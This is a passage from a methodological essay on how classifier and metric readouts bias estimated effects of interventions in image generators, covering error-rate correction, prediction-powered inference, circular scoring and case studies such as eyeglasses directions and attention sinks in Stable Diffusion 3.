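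In the eyeglasses example, suppose 20% of the faces look over 50, and the readout treats frames as a sign of age. Its sensitivity stays at 0.9, but its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.80 once the faces wear glasses. The table shows the results if the glasses leave apparent age unchanged, and if they make some people look younger:

| | No intervention | Glasses, same apparent age | Glasses, younger faces |
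|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| False "yes" answers | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Measured rate | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.305 |
| Measured effect | | +0.12 | +0.085 |
| True effect | | 0 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, the estimated effect is +0.12, but the true effect is zero. In the last column, the estimate indicates ageing although the faces look younger.

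The change in specificity is weighted by 1 − p, so it matters most for rare attributes. Many possible side effects, such as earrings or hats, are rare before the intervention, so even a small rise in false positives can look like a side effect.

A highly accurate readout can still bias the estimated effect. In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) define the "treatment effect bias" as the readout's average error with the treatment minus its average error without it. This definition also covers numerical scores, such as estimated ages. They show that a readout with an error rate of ε can have a bias of 2ε when half of the images are treated. A classifier with 95% accuracy could therefore produce an estimated effect of 0.10 where there is none, if all its errors were false positives on treated images.

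In one study, researchers applied one of two kinds of microparticle to an ant and filmed how much two nestmates groomed it. They trained 6,480 models to recognise grooming, using experts' labels for some of the videos, then compared the effect estimated from each model's output with the effect calculated from the experts' labels for all the videos. Even models with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.95 overestimated or underestimated the effect by up to 50%. At that accuracy, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is above 0.9, so if the error rates of yes/no labels were the same in both groups of ants, they would shrink the effect by less than 10% and never enlarge it. Most of the bias in the worst cases therefore probably came from errors that differed between the groups. Converting the models' scores to yes/no labels, which can hide small changes,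 increased the bias on average.

### Why interventions change a readout's errors

Interventions can produce images unlike the photographs the readout was trained on. For example, a segmentation model labelled parts of distorted bedrooms "sky". Error rates measured on ordinary images may be far too low for these images.

Latent interventions can change attributes that the readout uses as cues. For example, an age classifier may use glasses as a cue. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), editing attributes such as makeup and bangs shifted the scores of gender and age classifiers that were 95% accurate on their test sets. Some of that shift may reflect real changes in apparent gender or age, because edits often alter more than their target. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) had five people check pairs of faces edited to change apparent sex and remove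 the bad pairs.

Error rates can change even if the images look realistic and contain no misleading cues. If an intervention makes 30-year-olds look 45, none of them looks over 50, but they are closer to that cutoff, so the readout will make more mistakes. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) describes a similar problem with language models that grade essays. A writing course can move essays towards or away from the boundary between two grades, or make them easier to grade, so the model's errors can differ between students who took the course and those who didn't.

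*Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* (Cadei, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model used as a readout needs to be "blind", just as human raters do, which means it must not be able to guess the treatment except through the outcome. In the ant experiment, many models gave biased effect estimates even though the microparticles weren't visible in the videos. An age classifier can't be blind to an eyeglasses direction, because the glasses are visible in the picture. Covering the eye region would help, but it would also hide the wrinkles around the eyes.

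### More images don't remove the bias

Suppose researchers measure the false effect of +0.12 with more and more output pairs. If the measurements on the two sides were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly these (pairing would usually make them narrower):

| Output pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 to 0.13 |

More images make the interval narrower but leave its centre at 0.12, because the readout makes the same kind of error on every new batch. Researchers who were unsure whether there was an effect after 100 pairs would therefore be almost certain of one after 10,000, even though there is none.

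Teo and colleagues' real data show how a classifier's errors can make an interval miss the true value, although they measured a single rate and not an effect. From 30 batches of 400 faces, the classifier gave an interval of 60.2% to 61.8% for the share that looked female, well below the 64.2% found by hand. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that treated a model's predictions as true labels also missed the true value.

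### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation for the measured rate to recover the true one:

p̂ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the first example, it corrects the measured rates of 0.34 and 0.55 to 0.14/0.70 = 0.20 and 0.35/0.70 = 0.50, which gives the true effect of 0.30.

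Teo and colleagues used the same correction for generated images. Four classifiers gave raw estimates between 53.2% and 61.0% for the share of female faces in StyleGAN2's output. The corrected estimates were all between 63.4% and 63.8%, close to the 64.2% found by hand. Teo and colleagues measured the classifiers' error rates on real photographs and found that these rates were a good approximation for generated images. But the generator made those images without any intervention on its latents, so the result doesn't show that the rates would hold for altered images.

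Correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In the eyeglasses example, suppose researchers measure a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 on unaltered faces and use them to correct the rates for both unaltered and altered faces. The corrected rates are 0.17/0.85 = 0.20 for unaltered faces and 0.29/0.85 = 0.34 for altered ones. The false effect grows from 0.12 to 0.14 because dividing by J, which reverses the shrinking of a true effect, also enlarges a false one. With the correct specificity of 0.80 for altered faces, their corrected rate would be 0.14/0.70 = 0.20, and the false effect would disappear.

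The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Its approximate variance is

[ q(1 − q)/n + p̂²·Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − p̂)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/b ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of images that the readout scored. The error rates come from a images that people labelled as having the attribute and b that they labelled as not having it. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to 225 pregnant women and girls who took a rapid HIV test. The raw rate of 5.3% fell to 2.4% after correction, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the specificity, which rested on only 32 people without HIV. Researchers who study a rare side effect should therefore label plenty of images that don't have it.

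Sometimes no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that found no problems in a batch of an AI agent's conversations. A reported rate of 0% could mean that there were no problems or that the judge missed them all, and only human labels can show which. The same applies to a segmentation model with no class for what changed.

Researchers now also use this correction when language models grade text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, but had measured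 the rates without any pairs of that kind. They call the assumption that the rates still hold plausible but untested. Applying error rates from unaltered images to altered ones requires a similar assumption, and the intervention gives a specific reason to doubt it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the readout's average error directly, without needing its sensitivity and specificity. It combines automatic scores for many images with human labels for a few. If m is the readout's score and y the human label, the estimate is

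(average of m over all N images) + (average of y − m over the n labelled images).

The second part corrects the first. If the readout overestimates age by two years on average, the labelled images show this error and the correction subtracts it. The method works for any numerical score, and it gives the right answer on average however bad the readout is, as long as the labelled images are a random sample. Mozer points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s.

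An extension, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight λ for the automatic scores:

(average of y over the labelled images) + λ · (average of m over all images − average of m over the labelled images).

The estimator is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. The best value of λ is the covariance of y and m divided by the variance of m, so a readout that correlates weakly with the human labels gets little weight.

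#### Labels from both sides of the intervention

PPI can't fix intervention-dependent errors if researchers use one correction for all images. In the eyeglasses example, the readout's average error is +0.02 without the intervention (0.22 instead of 0.20) and +0.14 with it (0.34 instead of 0.20). If people label equally many images with and without the intervention, and researchers pool those images, the correction is −0.08. It changes the two rates to 0.14 and 0.26, so the estimated effect is still 0.12, when the true effect is 0.

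A correction that is the same on both sides cancels when researchers subtract one rate from the other. Mozer shows that the remaining bias depends only on the difference between the two average errors, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. Labelling only unaltered images has the same result, because it applies a correction of −0.02 to both sides. Separate corrections of −0.02 and −0.14 bring both rates to 0.20 and remove the false effect.

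With output pairs, the simplest design is to choose some pairs at random and have people label both images in each. Let d be the change in the readout's score within a pair and D the change in the human label. The estimated effect is then

(average of d over all pairs) + (average of D − d over the labelled pairs).

Suppose the true effect is zero, but the readout gives an average effect of +0.12 over 10,000 pairs. In 200 labelled pairs, the readout gives +0.13 and human labels give +0.02. The corrected effect is 0.12 + (0.02 − 0.13) = +0.01. If the difference between the human and readout effects has a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.08. This is much wider than the uncorrected interval of 0.11 to 0.13, but it includes the true effect.

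Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen with real data when errors differ between the two sides. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was higher by 0.048. But the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

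| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The raw judge favoured the wrong model, and correcting it with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. Separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful because J was very close to zero for Gemma. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value. With such a poor judge, PPI++ depends mostly on the human-labelled answers, so an unrepresentative sample may explain the overestimate.

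Fiedler recommends reporting J for each side, and the difference between the two with a confidence interval. If J clearly differs, researchers shouldn't use the same error rates for both sides, but the lack of a clear difference isn't enough to justify using them. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them, yet correcting both with the same error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead.

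As another check, Mozer suggests applying the whole procedure where there should be no effect. Faces with pasted-on frames would again be useful for the eyeglasses direction. If the procedure still detects ageing in them, some of the readout's error remains.

#### How many labels

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) gives the share of human labels a readout can save as the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%.

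For output pairs, the number of labels a classifier saves depends on the correlation between the changes D and d, not between the scores of single images. A classifier that ranks unrelated faces by age very well would still save few labels if it were bad at detecting three years of ageing within a pair, which is especially likely if glasses appear at the same time.

With very few labels, adding the readout can make the estimate worse, because researchers have to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2). For 27 labelled pairs, the minimum is 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels needed to detect an effect of a given size.

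All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If raters overlook a slightly warmer background that the readout detected, PPI will count the detection as an error and shrink the estimated side effect towards zero. Labelling both sides doesn't help if the raters also take glasses as a sign of age, because their errors then depend on the intervention.

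## When a readout seems to confirm an interpretation

Human labels can correct a readout's errors, but even an exact effect doesn't settle what a latent represents. A direction that raises the true rate of eyeglasses from 4% to 91% might represent eyeglasses. It might also represent old age or a studious look, with glasses as only one part of it. To get from "the eyeglasses score rose" to "this latent represents eyeglasses", researchers need four premises:

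- The readout tracks eyeglasses on these particular images.
- The readout would have shown other changes if there had been any.
- A control intervention would not have raised the score as much.
- The intervention keeps the generator near its normal operation.

### Higher scores without sunglasses

*FASTER* (2026), a paper on editing images by optimising a score, includes a case where the readout fails to track the attribute. To add sunglasses, the method adjusted the image to raise its CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text. The score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Another version of the method produced visible sunglasses but scored only 0.271, so choosing between the two by CLIPScore would have meant picking the image without sunglasses.

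An optimiser can exploit any change that the score responds to. Researchers who try many latent directions and keep the highest-scoring one are also searching for a high score, though less freely, because they are limited to images the generator can make.

A readout can also indicate success before anyone has intervened. In one part of D-Scope, Xu and colleagues tried to suppress artistic styles, and counted a style as suppressed when a classifier no longer recognised it. An existing classifier correctly identified the style of only 10% of the images from their two generators, so the measured suppression rate would have been roughly 90% with no intervention. The researchers trained a new classifier for each generator and kept the ten styles, out of 50, that both classifiers recognised reliably.

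To test this premise, researchers can compare the readout's scores with what people see in a sample of the altered images. The sample should include images in which the intervention plainly failed.

### Changes that the readout can't show

In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), image models edited the same pictures several times in a row. The average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale, while human ratings of quality fell by 44% on average. Someone relying on CLIPScore alone would have missed most of the damage.

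Sometimes the readout has no term for the change, as with the letterbox unit. A result of "no side effects" can therefore mean either that nothing else changed or that something changed that the readout has no term for.

Researchers can test whether a readout would detect a side effect by planting one. For example, they can take some unaltered faces, make the backgrounds slightly warmer in color by hand, and apply the readout to both versions. If it shows no difference, then finding no background change for the eyeglasses direction isn't evidence that the background stayed the same. This only tests for side effects that somebody has thought of, so it's still worth collecting some free descriptions.

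### Random features with the same scores

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with baselines in which either the feature directions or their activation patterns were restricted to random values. On a test of causal editing, the trained autoencoders scored 0.72 and the baselines 0.73. On interpretability, the trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and the baselines 0.87.

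The score of 0.72 can't show that training found meaningful features, although it may have found some. Without the baselines, the score could have been mistaken for evidence. On artificial data with known features, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance.

The right control depends on how researchers found the latent. If they proposed a direction in advance, comparing it with a single random direction of equal size is enough. If they picked the best of 5,000 learned features, they should compare it with the best of 5,000 random directions, because searching through more directions turns up closer matches by chance. In 512 dimensions, a typical random direction overlaps with the true eyeglasses direction by about 4%, but the best of 5,000 overlaps by about 16%.

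### Latents outside their normal range

To edit a real photograph with StyleGAN2, researchers must first find a latent code that reproduces it. Wu and colleagues found that searching directly for style parameters gave the most accurate copies, and searching for a shorter code of 512 numbers gave the least accurate. The order reversed when they compared how natural the pictures looked after editing. They explain that the extra freedom of style parameters lets the search find combinations of values that the generator never normally receives. A direction that works well on ordinary faces can produce artifacts when applied to these combinations.

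The size of the step also affects what a result shows. To find that the colour channels change colour but not shape, the team added noise 15 times as large as each channel's normal variation. This is strong evidence that the channels don't control shape, since a smaller disturbance would presumably change it even less. It is weaker evidence about what they do at ordinary values, where the change in colour might be barely visible.

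Researchers can record the latent's values over several thousand unaltered runs, then check whether setting it within that range produces the target effect. If glasses, for example, appear only when the latent is set above the largest recorded value, it may play no part in how the generator normally draws glasses.

### Circular scoring

Circular scoring can involve reusing the same data, the same instrument, or both. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* demonstrates the effect of reusing data with a simulation of two groups of 80 samples, each with 20,000 random features, so no classifier should have done better than 50%. A classifier reached 91% accuracy when the features were chosen for group differences in all of the data, including the test samples, but only 45% to 56% when they were chosen using the training samples alone.

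The equivalent mistake with latents is to try thousands of directions on 100 seeds, keep the one with the largest rise in the eyeglasses score, and report the rise on those same seeds. Measuring the rise on new seeds solves the problem.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a definition under which using data twice misleads only if the test result would depend on the selection even without a real effect. Picking well-lit faces and then measuring glasses is probably safe, but picking the faces with the lowest eyeglasses scores is not, because some of those scores are low through accidents of lighting or pose, and almost any disturbance will raise them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same problem with neurons. A treatment has no overall effect on their firing, but when researchers group them by their earlier activity, the less active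 ones seem to fire more.

Testing a direction on new seeds won't expose a classifier's errors if the same classifier was used to find the direction. Suppose a classifier's eyeglasses logit rises by 1 per step along a direction a, which adds glasses, and also by 1 per step along a perpendicular direction b, which only darkens the skin around the eyes. A search for the steepest rise will find the diagonal (a + b)/√2. One step along it raises the logit by √2, or about 1.41, but only half of that increase comes from glasses. The classifier will give the same result on every new batch of faces.

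How much a second classifier helps depends on whether it has the same shortcut:

| Second classifier's response to dark skin around the eyes | Measured rise | Part due to glasses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Half as strong | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Equally strong | 1.41 | 0.71 |

A second network trained on the same labels is a useful check on the first one's accidental sensitivities, because the two usually differ in these, but both are affected by any systematic errors in the labels. For CelebA, that risk depends on the attribute. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 images and disagreed about eyeglasses in only three, the fewest for any of the 40 attributes. So a second CelebA classifier is a reasonable check on the target effect of an eyeglasses direction.

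It is a poorer check on many side effects. An audit in *MAAD-Face* (2020) found that 85% of CelebA's labels were correct. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) points out that the labels distributed with the dataset contain many errors for "no beard" and "mouth slightly open", even though annotators agree well about both.

*A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends recording every score that influenced training or selection, then evaluating with different ones. *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025), a good example, discloses that one of its scores used the same CLIP encoder as its training. It repeats the scoring with a different encoder and finds that the methods rank in the same order within each group. It also includes a human study, which a shared encoder can't affect.

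### Equal scores and unequal edits

Wu and colleagues compare editing methods at equal changes in the target classifier's logit, so that a method can't appear to have fewer side effects just by making weaker edits. But two edits with the same logit change can still differ in how much they visibly change the target attribute. Suppose one method raises the grey-hair logit by 3 through hair colour alone, while another gets 2 from hair colour and 1 from wrinkles. The second method has turned the hair less grey, so the comparison understates its side effects for a given amount of grey hair. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair direction did add wrinkles in the team's examples, so the comparison probably understates StyleSpace's advantage.

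The opposite error occurs if an edit fools the classifier. Such an edit can reach the required logit with almost no visible change, so the other scores hardly move and the edit seems to have no side effects. To guard against this, the team inspected the 30 highest-ranked channels for each of 26 attributes. This inspection was important because the team relied on CelebA classifiers for almost everything else, including choosing the example images used to find the channels, setting the size of the edits and scoring the side effects. A better comparison would adjust each edit until people judged the hair to be equally grey.

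The choice of attributes also limits the conclusion. The inspection found working channels for 16 of the 26 attributes and none for the rest, such as "young" and "high cheekbones". The comparison of methods covers only gender, grey hair and lipstick, because all three methods had a direction for those. It shows that single channels have fewer side effects where they exist, but a working channel for age may not exist.

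### How D-Scope chooses and scores features

D-Scope, from September 2026, uses the same model, SigLIP 2, to find a feature, set the strength of the intervention and score the result. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, Xu and colleagues collect the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image, and average their vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations. A query such as "red dress" selects the feature whose average is closest to the query's vector. In a "contrastive" version, they first subtract the vector for "dress" to focus the search on the colour.

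They then add the feature's direction inside the outline of the dress at ten different strengths. For each strength, the target effect is

S(x', q) − S(x, q),

where S is the SigLIP 2 similarity between the query q and the part of the image around the dress. They report the strength with the largest effect for each image.

The feature's score depends only partly on how the feature was selected. The selection uses patches from other images and no intervention results, so a feature with red patches could still fail to turn anything red. But SigLIP 2's mistakes affect both steps. If it scores any brown table as wooden, a "brown" feature will be selected for "wooden table", and the resulting brown table will then score as more wooden.

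The choice of strength is fully circular, because the same score on the same image is used both to select the result and to measure it. If ten strengths changed the score only at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest change would still average about +0.015. Strengths along one direction don't vary independently, so the actual bias is probably smaller. But the average gains in the benchmark are only 0.014 to 0.033, and it doesn't include a comparison with a random feature whose strength is chosen the same way. The strongest setting also adds a vector 1.5 times as long as a typical activation, which may be well outside the generator's normal range. Choosing the strength on some seeds and using a different model to score it on others would remove most of these doubts.

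The best features achieved 86% of the gain from the direction computed from the desired image's activations. The strength was chosen from ten options for both, but SigLIP 2 was used to select the features and not the direction, so the ratio may overstate how well the features did. LPIPS outside the dress is a more independent measure. Contrastive selection raised the target score for all 15 autoencoders in each of three settings, but it reduced the change outside the target region for 8, 14 and 0 of them, respectively.

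Xu and colleagues separate the steps better in their style experiment. They chose each style's feature from its activations and scored the images with the new style classifiers. Suppressing a style's feature made the style unrecognisable in 53.8% of images from one generator and 44.0% from the other. These figures are probably a little high, because they come from the autoencoders that scored best among those that left other content mostly intact.

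As a control, the team applied the intervention for a different style, and the classifiers failed on 3.5% and 1.2% of the images. They failed on about the same share of unaltered images, so the control seems to have had no effect. This is probably because the method changes a feature only where it is unusually active, and a feature for watercolour is seldom active in a mosaic. The control shows that the choice of feature matters, but not that the mosaic style would remain after an equally large disturbance.

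### Attention sinks in Stable Diffusion 3

In a transformer, each token (a patch of the image or a piece of the prompt) gathers information from the others, with weights that add up to one. An attention sink is a token that receives far more than its share of the weight. Removing sinks can damage a language model's output, so many researchers assumed sinks were necessary. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, May 2026) tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 3.

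They measured the attention that token j receives as

m_j = (1/N) Σ_i A_ij,

where A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. For each attention head and denoising step, they found the token with the highest m_j and reduced its weight to practically zero. In the middle layer, where the sinks were strongest, this token's share fell from 9.5% to less than 0.001%. They generated images for 553 prompts, using the same seed with and without the intervention. With the modified code installed but switched off, the images were identical to the originals in every pixel.

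CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS-v2 predicts human preferences. The "FID shift" is the Fréchet distance between the altered and unaltered sets of images.

| Readout | One token removed | Five tokens removed | Conclusion from this readout alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | −0.0005 | +0.0011 | Sinks are unnecessary |
| HPS-v2 | +0.0003 | −0.0020 | One sink is unnecessary, but losing five slightly reduces quality |
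| LPIPS | 0.189 | 0.314 | Sinks have a large effect on the picture |
| FID shift | 432 | 996 | Removing sinks changes the kind of pictures produced |

A second preference score, ImageReward, gave the same result as CLIP-T and HPS-v2 for removing one token. So did a model that answers questions about images, which is a useful check because it doesn't depend on CLIP. In the example images, the requested subject usually remained, but the layout, viewpoint and colours changed. These changes are compatible with the scores, because a different picture can match the same prompt equally well.

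The FID shift of 432 suggests that the change was consistent across images. New seeds produced a distance of only 115, and a different sampling method produced 331. New seeds change every picture but not what the pictures have in common, so the much larger distance probably reflects a common change. The two comparison figures come from just 100 images, and small samples inflate FID, so the real gap may be larger.

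Wu and Summa also removed random tokens as a control, using 64 prompts and a stronger form of the intervention. Removing one sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, compared with 0.053 for a random token. They conclude that the change is specific to sinks. But the control matches the number of tokens removed, not the amount of attention they receive. The model has more than 4,000 tokens, so an average one receives less than 0.025% of the attention, and removing it is a far smaller disturbance than removing a sink. A fairer test would remove random tokens that together receive as much attention as the sink.

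### Margins for claiming no effect

A result may fail to reach statistical significance only because the study used too few images. To claim that an intervention has no effect, researchers need to state in advance the largest change they will count as no effect, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Wu and Summa set a margin of 0.002 in either direction for CLIP-T.

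Their main result meets this standard. For one token in one layer, the 95% interval runs from −0.0017 to +0.0007. With one token removed in each of three layers, or five tokens in one layer, the upper end reaches 0.0020, right at the margin. (The paper's two sets of CLIP-T results give opposite signs for two of these three conditions, but all the averages are small.)

Two tests on another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, also meet the standard with only 100 prompts, but some of the smaller experiments don't. With 64 prompts and 50 tokens removed, the interval runs from −0.008 to +0.004. Wu and Summa call the match with the prompt robust because the interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of four times the margin. In another series, with 32 prompts, they accepted a result as flat if the average was within the margin and the interval included zero. Using fewer prompts widens the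 interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet. One ImageReward result passed with an interval from −0.12 to +0.03, although the margin was 0.05.

The margin came from the noise in CLIP-T with 553 prompts, so it reflects which changes the study can detect rather than which changes matter. If removing a sink deleted the requested object from one image in 50 and lowered CLIP-T by 0.08 in those images, the average would fall by 0.0016, which would still count as no effect. Researchers could choose a more meaningful margin by deleting objects from a known share of images and measuring how far the average falls.

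A margin also applies only to the readout it was chosen for. When removing five tokens lowered HPS-v2 by 0.0020, Wu and Summa treated the drop as being at the edge of the margin, but they had chosen 0.002 for CLIP-T, which has a different scale. When more tokens were removed, removing sinks lowered HPS-v2 more than removing random tokens did, by 0.005 at 10 tokens and 0.020 at 50.

### An example from chemistry

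*Latent Molecular Rollout Towards Causal World Models* (Wang, November 2026) seems to offer an example outside images. Wang trained a system to move a molecule's latent state so that its acidity changes by a requested amount. The correlation between requested and measured changes was −0.02 with a separately fitted linear readout and 0.585 with a network trained as part of the system. Wang concluded that control over the size of the change depends on the readout.

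This example is unsound because both readouts fail on known cases, so we can learn little about the system from their disagreement. Wang also applied the network to the real differences between the latent states of pairs of molecules with known acidities, and the correlation was −0.09. The linear readout is almost perpendicular to those differences, so it can't measure them either.

In another case, Wang optimised the model's inputs until its hidden state matched a target with a cosine of 0.99997, yet only 1 of 80 generated molecules changed. The cosine doesn't show that the optimisation worked, because the target was only about 0.8% of the state's length away from the starting point, and a state that hadn't moved at all would have had almost exactly the same cosine.

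In a simpler test, Wang added the displacement directly to the hidden state, at up to about 1.6% of the hidden state's length, and none of the 80 molecules changed. A readout attached to the hidden state could have registered an effect in every case, so researchers who make claims about outputs have to measure outputs. Larger displacements might still have changed the molecules.

### The eyeglasses direction through five readouts

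The invented direction adds glasses, makes faces look three years older and warms the background. Each readout supports a different interpretation when used alone:

| Readout | What is noticed | What is missed | Interpretation that seems confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person describing the pair | Glasses, and perhaps the ageing | Probably the background | The latent adds glasses and nothing else |
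| Attribute classifier for glasses and age | A rise in both scores | The background, and whether the skin really looks older | The latent combines glasses with age |
| Segmentation model | New "eyeglasses" pixels in the right place | Ageing and colour | The latent adds one object and leaves the rest alone |
| Perceptual distance | A total change of 0.15 | What changed, and that two thirds of it is background | The latent is strong, whatever it represents |
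| Vision-language model | Glasses, and perhaps age if asked | Possibly the background, depending on the model and the question | The latent adds glasses, with a fluent description that seems complete |

Three of the five readouts suggest a pure eyeglasses latent, but their agreement adds little evidence because all three can miss the warmer wall. The distance is more useful in combination with the others. If the glasses account for only a fifth of the distance, most of the change is still unexplained.

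### Narrow readouts for narrow claims

One could reply that a narrow claim needs only a narrow readout. Someone who claims only that moving along n puts glasses on most faces doesn't need to measure the colour of the wall.

This is correct, but the claim still requires a readout that tracks glasses on the altered images, and *FASTER*'s missing sunglasses show that even this requirement can go unmet. It also requires a control if the claim is that this direction adds glasses more than other directions do. It doesn't require a complete list of side effects.

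"This latent represents eyeglasses" is a much broader claim than "changing this latent raises the eyeglasses score." Suppose one latent adds only glasses, another adds glasses and three years of age, and a third turns people into elderly professors with glasses, grey hair and bookshelves behind them. All three could raise the eyeglasses score by 0.87, so a readout for glasses can't distinguish them. A researcher who used the third latent to test whether glasses confuse a face recognition system would get a misleading answer, because that latent also changes age, hair and background.

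Wu and Summa restrict their main conclusion to scores for prompt matching and preference, and the evidence supports that conclusion when one token is removed. They also write that sinks can be suppressed safely, which is a broader claim. Someone generating a video could not rely on it, because the layout has to stay the same from one frame to the next. Wu and Summa warn that such uses may need extra constraints.
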